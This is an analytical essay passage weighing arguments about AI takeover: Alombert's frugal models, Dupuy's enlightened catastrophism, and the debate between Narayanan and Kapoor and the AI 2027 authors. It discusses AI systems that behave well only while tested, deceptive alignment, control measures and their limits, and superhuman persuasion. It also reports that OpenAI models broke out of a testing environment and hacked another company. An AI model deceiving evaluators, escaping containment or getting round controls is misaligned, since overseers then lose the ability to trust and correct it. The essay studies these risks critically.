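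She proposes small models for particular tasks instead of general systems. They would run locally, learn from vetted data, and automate only what people have collectively chosen to automate. Lemoine says that a model with three to seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) can already run on a personal computer. Both men hope that factories, farmers and lawyers will find such models more useful than the giant ones.

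Alombert wants to encourage platforms that Stiegler called *contributive*, meaning that the people who use them also help to make them. Wikipedia is the best known. Its editors argue over each article under public rules, and readers trust the result because they can see how people reached it. On Tournesol, a project led by the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang, citizens judge videos on criteria such as clarity and reliability, and an algorithm recommends videos based on those judgements instead of the number of clicks. Pol.is lets large numbers of people deliberate about proposed laws and finds points on which opposing groups agree. Alombert would also make the large AI companies pay into a democratically managed fund for such projects, since they have taken their training material from the common culture. She also wants rules, including one that would stop chatbots from saying "I". These practical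 suggestions go some way to meeting Chatonsky's worry, because users of such platforms help judge what is good for them.

Alombert asks why the digital industry does not study the side effects of new systems before selling them widely, as drug companies must. Many people who fear an AI takeover would gladly accept such a rule. But a trial is less reassuring for a capable AI system than for a drug. A pill has the same effect on a patient whether or not anyone is running a trial, while an AI system that could tell when its developers were testing it might behave well until they stopped. Alombert does not address the factual question of whether present systems do this. Her analogy was meant for harms such as dependence and loss of attention, and it works well for those.

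The small models Alombert recommends would do more to prevent takeover than her dismissal of superintelligence does. If the world took her advice, there would be few or no systems of the kind Carlsmith describes, and his argument would have little or nothing to apply to. But somebody would have to stop the companies and governments that didn't take it. The French plan she mocks was justified by the need to compete, and a country that restricted itself to frugal local models would face the same pressure from those that did not. To counter companies that push the other way, she proposes regulation, taxes and public money, and she says much of the policy remains to be invented.

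## Jean-Pierre Dupuy's enlightened catastrophism

Alombert, writing in La Vie des idées, treats the fear of threatening "digital minds" as mythology. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, another French philosopher of technology, has worked for more than twenty years on the opposite worry, that we know a catastrophe is coming but do not believe it. He proposes that we regard the catastrophe as a fixed part of our future, so that we have a strong enough reason to prevent it. He calls this *enlightened catastrophism*, or *enlightened doomsaying* in English, and set it out in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), which came out in English some twenty years later as *How to Think About Catastrophe*.

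Dupuy does not belong to Stiegler's tradition. He was born in 1941, trained as an engineer, and taught at the École Polytechnique in Paris and at Stanford. According to the summary of *Time and Catastrophe*, an interview with him, he was the first chair of the ethics committee of the French nuclear safety authority. He draws on René Girard's theory of violence and on several critics of industrial civilisation, including Hans Jonas, Günther Anders and Ivan Illich. Jonas wanted an ethics that takes responsibility for technology's distant effects. Anders thought that modern people had become ashamed of being born instead of manufactured. Illich argued that modern institutions end up defeating their own purposes.

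Dupuy differs most clearly from Stiegler on the atomic bomb, which Stiegler refused to call bad in itself. In *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023), Dupuy calls the mere possession of nuclear weapons a moral abomination.

### Knowing without believing

Dupuy applied his method to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, in *Living with Uncertainty*, an essay with the physicist Alexei Grinbaum. Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) observe that governments used to wait for a catastrophe before acting, as though only the event itself could count as evidence that it was coming. They think catastrophes are an exception to philosophers' usual assumption that anyone who knows something also believes it. We may have undisputed evidence that a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it will happen.

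Dupuy and Grinbaum attribute people's inaction to the lack of precedent. People decide what to do by comparing the present case with earlier ones, and they have nothing to compare a unique event with, so they do nothing if they are free to. Dupuy and Grinbaum find support in a puzzle devised by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds ten red balls and ten black ones, and another holds twenty balls in unknown proportions. You choose an urn and bet on a colour. Since you may bet on whichever colour you think more likely, the mystery urn can't be the worse choice, yet Ellsberg found that leading economists tended to prefer the urn with the known mixture. This shows that people dislike unknown odds, but everyone in the puzzle has to bet, so it is little evidence about people who may refuse.

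The puzzle about belief also fits some dangers better than others. Nobody seriously doubts that nuclear arsenals exist and could kill a large part of humanity, so our calm about them needs explaining. But most people who dismiss a takeover by a superintelligence don't know that one will happen, and neither do the people who fear it. Someone who ignores a risk that Carlsmith put at about 5% may be careless, but they aren't failing to believe something they know.

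Dupuy and Grinbaum do not think the precautionary principle can help. They quote a French law of 1995, under which a lack of certainty must not delay "effective and proportionate" measures against grave and irreversible damage. They object that nobody can say what is proportionate to damage of unknown size. The law also rests on the assumption that we know what we don't know and that research will fill the gap, but research sometimes uncovers complications that leave us less sure than before. Many complex systems also have tipping points, and a comparison of costs and benefits that is reassuring far from a tipping point is useless close to one.

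### The prophet of doom

Jonas thought that the power of modern technology obliges us to foresee its consequences and to attend first to the worst. Those who do this prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so if the worst doesn't happen, Jonas thought it would be very unjust to mock them for a mistake that may be to their credit. Dupuy's *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020) starts from this remark. A prophet who succeeds in preventing doom has announced a future that never arrives, and so looks like a false prophet.

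A conditional warning avoids the paradox. Bison futé, the French traffic service, tells motorists how bad the jams will be if they don't change their plans. If they do and the roads are clear, the forecast was still correct. Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same form, since it would not be proved wrong if nobody built a superintelligence. But Dupuy thinks that a merely possible catastrophe does not motivate us enough, because it might equally not happen. A prophet instead announces the one future that will actually happen.

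If people listen to the prophet, the prophecy has to allow for its own effect on them. A forecast that is still correct after people react to it is called a *fixed point* in mathematics. Suppose 9,000 cars would take a road if nobody made a forecast, and one driver stays at home for every two cars forecast. If the forecast is 9,000 cars, only 4,500 take the road and the forecast is wrong. With a forecast of 6,000 cars, 3,000 drivers stay at home and exactly 6,000 cars take the road.

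A fixed point is harder to find for a catastrophe. The table shows how, in Dupuy's view, people respond to four different announcements.

| Announcement | Response | Outcome | Does it come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is certain, whatever we do | People give up | Catastrophe | Yes |
| Catastrophe is coming | People act to prevent it | No catastrophe | No |
| All will be well | People grow careless | Catastrophe | No |
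| All will be well, barring an accident | People stay afraid and keep acting | No catastrophe, barring an accident | Yes |

The first row describes the French "collapsologists", who expect industrial society to break down. One of them, Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that this was certain to happen around 2030, and that people could now change its course only marginally. Dupuy thinks their cause is just, but that their certainty spreads panic and helps to bring about what they predict. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who said in 1949 that people who are sure war is coming help to cause it, while people who are sure of peace drift carelessly into war. Dupuy therefore wants the announcement in the last row, which uses the prospect of catastrophe as a deterrent while keeping alive the hope that it won't happen.

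The whole table depends on the assumptions about psychology that make up its second column. Dupuy doesn't measure how people respond, and a warning that spurs one audience to act may well discourage another.

Prophets who were simply wrong can also use Jonas's remark to defend themselves. If a warning goes out and nothing happens, either the warning worked or there was no danger. To tell which, we have to find out whether people acted on the warning and whether the disaster would have happened if they hadn't. Self-replicating nanomachines alarmed many people around the time of Dupuy and Grinbaum's essay. They have not appeared, more likely because nobody managed to build them than because people heeded the warnings.

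### Occurring time and projected time

Dupuy thinks finding the right announcement requires a different conception of time. He calls the ordinary conception *occurring time*, in which the past is fixed and the future branches like a decision tree. People who plan by writing several scenarios use this conception. In *projected time*, the future is fixed, and past and future determine each other in a loop. People expect a certain future, their expectation makes them act, and their actions produce the future they expected.

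In occurring time, we hold the past fixed and ask what would follow from each of our options. In projected time, causes still come before their effects, but we hold the future fixed and ask what we must be doing now for it to come about. If we imagine ourselves acting differently, we must also imagine that a different future was coming all along and that people expected it. Dupuy developed the idea partly through Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about somebody who has already acted on a prediction of what you will choose.

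Dupuy's example of projected time is the French five-year plans. Through consultation and study, the planners looked for an image of the future that people would want and believe they could achieve. If every firm takes the planned growth as settled and invests accordingly, the growth should follow. Everybody knows that the future depends on what they do, but they agree to treat it as fixed.

Enlightened catastrophism uses the loop for the opposite purpose. Dupuy and Grinbaum ask for an image of the future that is repulsive and credible enough to make us act against it. An image that entirely prevented its own realisation would not be a fixed point, so they keep the catastrophe in the future but give it a tiny, nonzero weight. They insist that this weight is not a probability. Their example is the London police commissioner Sir John Stevens, who said in March 2004 that a terrorist attack would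 inevitably get through, and that his job was to make sure it did not. Sixteen months later, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport network.

Dupuy rejects as absurd the common summary of his view, that we should treat the catastrophe as certain. Certainty is a state of mind, whereas an event is necessary if it cannot fail to happen, whatever anybody thinks. Dupuy holds that the future is necessary but that it is not yet settled which future this is, because an event becomes necessary only by happening. Once it has happened, it will always have been necessary. Timothy Bryar's *MAD Thinking*, a review of Dupuy's two books on the subject, illustrates this with rain. When the pressure, temperature and other conditions are right, it must rain, but we learn only when the rain starts that they were right.

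### Nuclear deterrence

Dupuy's model for all this is nuclear war. In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Dupuy (2021) asks whether the threat of retaliation explains why there has been no nuclear war since 1945. He thinks the historical record can't settle the question and we have to answer it by reasoning.

Suppose you have threatened to retaliate, but an enemy attacks anyway and destroys part of your country. Retaliating would now escalate the war until both sides were annihilated, so if you are even slightly rational, you won't do it. Your enemy can work this out in advance and has no reason to fear the threat. Deterrence also lacks what Dupuy calls a demonstration effect. Criminal law deters people partly because they see what happens to those who break it, but even one demonstration of nuclear retaliation would be the catastrophe that deterrence is meant to prevent.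 Bryar summarizes the problem by saying that deterrence must work perfectly in order to work, but fails if it works perfectly.

Some theorists replied with a doctrine called *existential deterrence*, which doesn't require the threat. Dupuy quotes the philosopher David Lewis: "It is our military capacities that matter, not our intentions". The arsenals are frightening enough simply by existing, so nobody has to believe that the victim would choose to retaliate. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought deterrence worked well partly because people feared it might fail.

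Dupuy argues that existential deterrence makes sense only in projected time, where the future is fixed. If the future branches, each side can persuade itself that nobody will ever take the branch that leads to mutual destruction. Neither side can reason away an escalation that is part of a fixed future. But if the future included only the escalation, either the war would come and deterrence would have failed, or the prospect would frighten everybody into preventing it, and it would not have been the future. So Dupuy concludes that the future includes both the war and its absence, with the war as an accident that has not happened yet.

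He finds this confirmed in the several dozen times, during the Cold War and afterwards, that the world came very close to nuclear war. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that luck had saved us. Dupuy suggests that these narrow escapes may also have protected us by keeping us from getting used to the danger. He compares his own shock at learning that his daughter had flown from Rio to Paris with Air France the day before a plane on the same service disappeared at sea. If she had flown a year earlier, the flight would not have frightened him in the same way.

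Dupuy himself mentions a simpler explanation of deterrence. Nuclear strategists on both sides have held that a moderate probability of mutual annihilation deters an attack. An attacker only has to think that anger, confusion or standing orders might lead to retaliation, even if it would be irrational, and a 1% chance of losing everything is usually too much. This explains Brodie's lurking fear without any claim about the nature of time. Dupuy rejects the explanation because he doesn't think probabilities apply to unique events. Such probabilities can't be frequencies, but people do bet on elections, and each election happens only once.

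If it takes near misses to keep people afraid, Dupuy's method should work best where disasters give some warning. It would therefore suit the future Carlsmith expects from AI better than the one MIRI expects, in which there would be no near misses.

Dupuy uses his theory to condemn nuclear weapons. If the United States could keep the peace only by threatening to kill a million North Korean civilians, forming the intention to kill them would be right judged by its consequences. Judged by duties, killing them is wrong, so intending to kill them seems wrong too. Defenders of deterrence answer that they intend the killing only so that they will never have to do it. Dupuy thinks this answer fails in projected time, where the possible and the actual coincide, so that a state that can kill a billion people has, in a sense, already killed them. This is a surprising claim, since those people are alive,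 and anyone who doubts that deterrence needs projected time has no reason to accept it. One critic, in a letter to Inference, objected to the whole project, arguing that dwelling on a concept as flawed as deterrence increases the risk of catastrophe.

### Machines meant to surprise their makers

In the nanotechnology essay, Dupuy and Grinbaum give a reason to expect that some new technologies will escape control. They trace it to a lecture the mathematician John von Neumann gave at Caltech in 1948. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had recently shown that a network of simplified neurons could carry out any behaviour that somebody could describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann doubted that their result was much use for our most complicated behaviour. We can describe how to recognise a triangle, but if we tried to describe everything people do when they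 notice that one thing looks like another, the simplest description might be the network that does this.

Von Neumann then conjectured that there is a threshold of complexity below which organisation can only decay and above which complexity can grow. He supposed that at the same threshold it becomes simpler to build a thing than to describe what it will do. The builder of such a machine would be as helpless before it as we are before complicated natural phenomena.

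Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that the engineer's job is changing. A traditional engineer starts with a function and designs a structure to perform it. The new engineer sets a complex process going to find out what it does, and knows he has succeeded when it surprises him. Anyone who hopes to manufacture life must want such surprises, because living things produce novelty. Dupuy and Grinbaum expect us to lose control of our creations "by design", and not by mistake as the sorcerer's apprentice did.

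Dupuy repeats the argument in *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, a Metanexus essay. There he quotes Kevin Kelly, whom Stiegler also relied on in arguing against Bostrom. Kelly held that a technology's power grows with its tendency to get out of control, and that "unless we can worry about a technology, it is not revolutionary enough".

This fits present-day AI rather well. It also adds a motive to MIRI's point that such systems are "grown" more than designed, since builders will not hurry to eliminate surprise if they value it.

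But engineers can want a program to find surprising means to the end they chose without wanting it to pursue a different end, as a misaligned system would. The people who train a program to play Go hope it will find moves they would never have thought of, but they don't want it to start losing on purpose. Von Neumann's threshold also concerns only what we can describe and predict. A hurricane is hard to predict and nobody controls it, but it has no goals that would lead it to resist our precautions. The conjecture therefore supports the claim that we can't interpret what we build, and not instrumental convergence, which is about systems that pursue goals.

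Not all of nanotechnology fit the description, either. Dupuy and Grinbaum admit that most of its products were new materials whose main danger was that they might be toxic. *Nanomachine*, a later paper in the same journal, distinguishes von Neumann's uncontrolled machines from ordinary mechanical ones, and places Eric Drexler's imagined molecular machines mainly in the mechanical group.

### What Dupuy has written about AI

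Dupuy does not discuss superintelligence or recent AI systems in any of these essays. In the introduction to *The War That Must Not Occur*, he lists nanobiotechnologies, synthetic biology, human genome editing "and the like" as technologies that might escape their inventors' control, but does not mention AI. His 2020 article on prophecy mentions predictive policing, in which the police use data to forecast crimes, but only to illustrate the paradox of a prediction that prevents what it predicts.

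Dupuy's remarks on artificial intelligence are mostly about its early history. In the Metanexus essay, he calls it a trap to ask whether we could one day build a machine that thinks. The founders of cybernetics, the postwar science of control and communication in animals and machines, would have replied that we are only machines ourselves. Dupuy says that they and the cognitive scientists who followed always aimed to mechanise the mind, never to humanise the machine. He finds this arrogant and degrading, because the scientist who explains the mind as a mechanism hopes to remake it at will, like a god, but has already reduced his own mind to a thing. Dupuy fears that people who think of themselves this way will lack the moral resources to limit what they do.

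The view that Dupuy would take a misaligned superintelligence seriously is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because he thinks that enormous catastrophes deserve our attention as soon as they are possible and that engineers have begun to court the loss of control. But he also says that the dreams behind a technology can do harm whether or not anybody realises them, because they change how we see ourselves. A reader of the cybernetics essay could take superintelligence as one more such dream and worry more about the dreamers than about the machine, which would bring Dupuy closer to Alombert.

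### Which catastrophes deserve the method

Dupuy's rule is that when the stakes are beyond human measure, we may regard a catastrophe as bound to occur once it becomes possible. Nuclear war is possible in a practical sense because the bombs and missiles exist, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence. If the rule applies to superintelligence just because we can't exclude the possibility, it also applies to an engineered plague and a permanent worldwide tyranny.

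We can't regard all of these catastrophes as our fixed future, and the measures against them may conflict. Someone who focuses on the plague might want powerful AI as soon as possible to develop vaccines, while someone who focuses on AI takeover would want to stop its development. To choose between them, we need some idea of which is likelier and by how much, but Dupuy has ruled out using probabilities. He speaks of a greater or smaller "degree" of future necessity and of the "weight" of a catastrophe, but gives no method for comparing the weights of two catastrophes.

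False alarms can do great harm. Dupuy says that in the nuclear age one must treat every alert from an early-warning system as true, whether it is or not. This is good advice if it means checking every alert, but it would be disastrous if it meant launching, and he reports that Russian doctrine treats any approaching missile as nuclear and permits a launch before it lands. He also describes a pre-emptive strike as a reply to an attack that has not happened, made as if it had. That is very close to applying the reasoning of projected time to military decisions. A government convinced that a rival's AI was bound to take over might bomb the rival's data centres, or rush to build its own system first. Dupuy's method gives us a strong motive to act but doesn't help us tell which actions would prevent the catastrophe and which would hasten it.

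Milder false alarms cost money, prevent useful inventions, and make people less patient, so they may be slower to listen next time. Dupuy's complaint about the panic that the collapsologists cause suggests he would accept this.

### Whether projected time is coherent

The loop itself is harmless, since plans and forecasts do influence the things they are about. The future could also be fixed and still depend on what we do, much as the past is fixed although it depended on what people did.

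If the future we hold fixed in the loop contains the catastrophe, we can't consistently expect to prevent it. Dupuy replies that until the time comes the future contains both the catastrophe and its absence, and that whichever happens will turn out to have been necessary. He compares this to a quantum superposition, in which a system is in two states at once, but doesn't want to press the analogy. Before the event, this leaves us where occurring time left us, with two possible outcomes and no knowledge of which it will be. If the outcome becomes necessary only afterwards, its necessity can't give anyone the extra reason to act beforehand that Dupuy wanted it to supply.

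Declerck and Macraigne (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, that Dupuy's quarrel with the collapsologists is largely unfounded and results from misunderstandings on both sides. They prefer to think about collapse using a distinction between events and situations, which they take from Gaston Berger, the founder of the French school of foresight.

It is also doubtful that the method can work on people who understand it. Dupuy admits that a prophet does better if the listeners don't know that the prophecy takes their reactions into account. Yet in the version he prefers, a society knowingly adopts the fixed future as a convention. People try this on a small scale when they set their watches five minutes fast, and many soon learn to subtract the five minutes.

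The practical advice does not depend on the metaphysics. Dupuy and Grinbaum want scientists, officials and the public to keep reassessing where a technology is going, and to revise their standards as well as their predictions, because each prediction changes the situation it describes. The Foresight Institute's blog post *Nanotechnology advice from philosopher & physicist surprisingly useful* praises the advice in its title, though its writer admits to not finishing the essay and to glazing over at the sentences on projected time.

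### What it adds to expected value

The usual argument for preventing a catastrophe multiplies how bad it would be by how likely it is. Carlsmith's 5% is already more than enough to justify prevention on this argument, which doesn't require anyone to regard the takeover as fixed. A measure that reduced the chance to 4% would be worth a hundredth of everything humanity stands to lose from a takeover. Dupuy gives someone who puts the chance at one in a billion no reason to change that figure. His method starts from a danger we already have reason to recognise, so it is not evidence for or against any of Carlsmith's six premises.

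Dupuy and Grinbaum argue that expected value leaves out something about responsibility. If two-thirds of the balls in an urn are black, betting on black is right even if a white ball comes out. When a drunk driver skids over a pedestrian crossing, however, we judge him far more harshly if he kills a child than if the crossing is empty, although he drove in exactly the same way. Philosophers call this *moral luck*. Dupuy and Grinbaum think that a society that develops dangerous technologies is in the driver's position, since its descendants will judge it by what happened and not by the odds.

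This judgment of the driver is debatable, since many people would say he did the same wrong in both cases. But the comparison shows a weakness in the urn example. Someone who bets on black every time will come out ahead in the long run, whereas a civilisation that gambles with its survival has no long run in which to make up its losses. This is a reason to be more cautious than the multiplication alone suggests, and it doesn't depend on projected time.

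Their most useful addition is the point that a published forecast affects what happens. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises depend partly on whether people notice early failures and respond to them, which depends on what experts have told them to expect. An estimate of 5% might make people careful enough to bring the true risk below 5%, or it might seem small enough to ignore, so that the risk rises. MIRI's estimate of more than 90% without a strong government response might prompt that response. It might also persuade an engineer that somebody will build superintelligence anyway and that it may as well be her. Expected-value calculations normally take the probability as given, but anyone who publishes one about AI has to consider how readers will respond to it.

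## The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there, think the history of earlier inventions is a better guide to AI than the catastrophe Dupuy asks us to keep in view. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread gradually, that people and institutions will shape its effects, and that we can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

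Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and decline to give probabilities. This limits how far the essay can answer Carlsmith. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 5% also thinks a future without one is far more likely, and so can accept most of the essay's predictions. To lower that estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor have to give reasons to find at least one of Carlsmith's six premises less likely.

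### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and institutions adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden jump in what AI can do in a laboratory need not cause a sudden jump in its effects.

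"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its historical model. Nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity's benefits still hardly showed in the productivity statistics. They came when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. More complicated models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed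 antibiotics for sepsis.

This argument bears on Carlsmith's second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy systems that make plans and understand power. It weakens the premise less than one might expect, because his deadline is 2070. If AI takes forty years to transform the economy, as electricity did, it will have done so by about 2065, counting from the date of the essay.

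The fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Two weeks before their essay appeared, the group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Scott Alexander, a doctor and one of the scenario's authors, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may spend years choosing a prediction tool, but its doctors can already ask a chatbot about a patient.

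Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, September 2025) that the number of people with access to a capability matters little compared with how often they use it and for what. The two sides cite very different figures.

| Who uses AI | Figure | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, August 2024 | 40% used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours | Narayanan and Kapoor |
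| ChatGPT users, almost a year after "thinking" models came out | Under 1% used them on any given day | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis | 11% in 2023, 12% in 2024 | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions | 76% | AI Futures Project |
| Legal professionals using AI | 19%, rising to 79% in one year | AI Futures Project |
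| Government employees | 51% use it daily or several times a week | AI Futures Project |

The figures for doctors probably differ so much because the surveys asked different questions. None of the figures is later than 2025, but the wider economy still looked fairly normal in 2026. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) accepts the claim that AI's effects on jobs are slow. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the essay, growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

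Average adoption is the wrong measure for the takeover argument, however, because a takeover would require only a few very capable systems with enough access. Alexander says that the adopters who matter most are the AI companies themselves, governments and armies. The companies face little regulation and can use a new model as soon as they have it. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded part of this in May 2026, writing that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology before doing harm with it. They meant people who misuse AI, but a misaligned system wouldn't have to wait either. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that OpenAI's models broke out of an internal testing environment in July and hacked another company, so it isn't safe to assume that risks begin only when a product reaches its users.

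The two sides disagree most deeply about what would happen if AI systems did most AI research. Alexander expects this to start a loop of self-improvement between 2027 and 2035, ending in systems that could get round most obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor think the loop would run into limits outside the AI systems. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because nobody could let them learn by crashing, while the program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Alexander points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the world allows much faster learning. A teenager has already spent some sixteen years watching how objects and people move. But the comparison still shows that self-driving cars took so long partly because present machines learn poorly from experience, and this could change. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis is more likely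 to be wrong if somebody achieves self-improvement.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, repeats many of Alexander's objections with newer evidence. It also suggests that the essay is still popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well be so, but it doesn't refute the essay, just as the fact that the argument for takeover flatters engineers doesn't refute that argument.

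### Power and intelligence

Like Kevin Kelly, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could sit far above us. They think "superintelligence", as people usually conceive it, is incoherent, and that we should instead talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor say modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with those ancestors.

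Alexander replies with a half-joking 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, who use the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size also has several dimensions, and it is hard to say whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person. As with Kelly's objection, the argument for takeover doesn't need a single scale.

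Narayanan and Kapoor rely little on the point about definitions. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, which grants much of Carlsmith's first premise, but they deny that capability has to turn into power. They argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI, so a human team with good tools should be able to keep up with any machine.

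The claim that humans with AI can match AI assumes that the AI does what the humans want, so it can't show that misalignment is harmless. A misaligned system on the human team might give bad advice or withhold information, and people would then have to rely on whatever weaker systems they could trust.

### Persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor think that humans already perform close to the limit set by chance in many areas, including forecasting and persuasion. They make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Persuasion is one of the powers on Carlsmith's list, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI will be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded.

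*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

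The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, and the AI still won. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

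In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Strictly speaking, this doesn't test the prediction. People lose nothing by changing their opinion of a policy, and few would say that giving a pound to charity is against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus. The effects also faded. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers followed up 5 to 10 months later. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

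The results do count against the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the best human persuaders were near the limit and that speed was irrelevant in most areas outside games like chess. In text conversations, the best humans were well short of the limit, and speed accounted for the difference. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or consult an AI while they talked, so a person with tools might have done better. The fading of the effect is also little comfort if a system needs its overseer to make only one bad decision. A more informative test would be whether an AI could talk a trained employee into breaking a security rule they had good reason to keep.

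Forecasting leaves less room for improvement. Suppose that, on the best evidence anyone could have, an event has a 70% chance of happening. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average. Someone who says 60% averages 0.22, only slightly worse.

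Alexander grants that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be where humans are now. In 1980, people might have thought the best pundits had reached it. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", who did better, and later methods of combining many people's forecasts did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that they never meant a fixed limit. Better polls and tools, including AI, improve human forecasters too. This makes the prediction more plausible but harder to refute, because a human team that may use any AI can copy its forecast and never do worse than the AI.

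Forecasting tournaments partly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. On the forecasting site Metaculus, AI systems can enter the seasonal Metaculus Cup alongside people. Finishing first in one season is impressive, but it shows only that an AI beat the other entrants, while the prediction is mainly about trained teams with simple tools. Luck also affects the results. If every question were like the example above, the perfect forecaster would need well over 300 independent questions before its lead over the 60% forecaster was clearly more than chance. An AI that beat the combined forecast of skilled humans season after season would be much better evidence against the prediction.

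### Control without alignment

Most researchers who fear takeover hope to prevent it through alignment, by giving AI systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this useful but don't want to depend on it. They also don't want a person to approve every action, since that person will start to approve actions without scrutiny, or less scrupulous competitors will win. They prefer the many methods between these two approaches, which engineers already use for other dangerous systems. Auditors can test a system before and after its release. Circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a set limit. Under the security rule of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires.

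They expect firms to want such controls, because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and did best commercially, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They concede that the market has not worked this way in social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm.

These arguments mainly challenge Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, that deployed systems will seek power and cause great damage, and that this will grow into permanent disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the third premise's claim that dangerous systems will still look attractive to deploy. They argue that if a robot broke traffic laws or stole when told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down long before anybody trusted it with something important.

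The example doesn't fit Bostrom's agent very well. An agent whose final goal is paperclips may understand exactly what people want, want something else, and see that it should behave well until it is hard to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility, known as deceptive alignment, and describe deception as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They argue that defenders have advantages because they can examine the system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. Alexander answers that such precautions are like good passwords, which keep out ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence service. Intelligence services worry about whether their own staff are loyal, however good their computer security is.

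In a later joint statement with the *AI 2027* camp, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that alignment is unsolved and that, on the current trajectory, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. This partly concedes Carlsmith's third premise, so safety depends more on control. If we thought controls were good enough to cut the probability of his fourth premise from 65% to 30% and of his fifth from 40% to 10%, his total would fall from 5.1% to about 0.6%. To justify those cuts, we would need to be confident that controls would still work on systems far more capable than today's. The statement records only disagreement on that point, because the *AI 2027* camp expects controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

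They also agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), defined as systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if anybody develops and deploys such systems within a decade. They expect it to take far longer, because they think such a system would have to learn from experience in the world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. But Carlsmith's systems need to beat people only at some tasks that bring power, so they could arrive well before strong AGI, while most jobs still looked normal.

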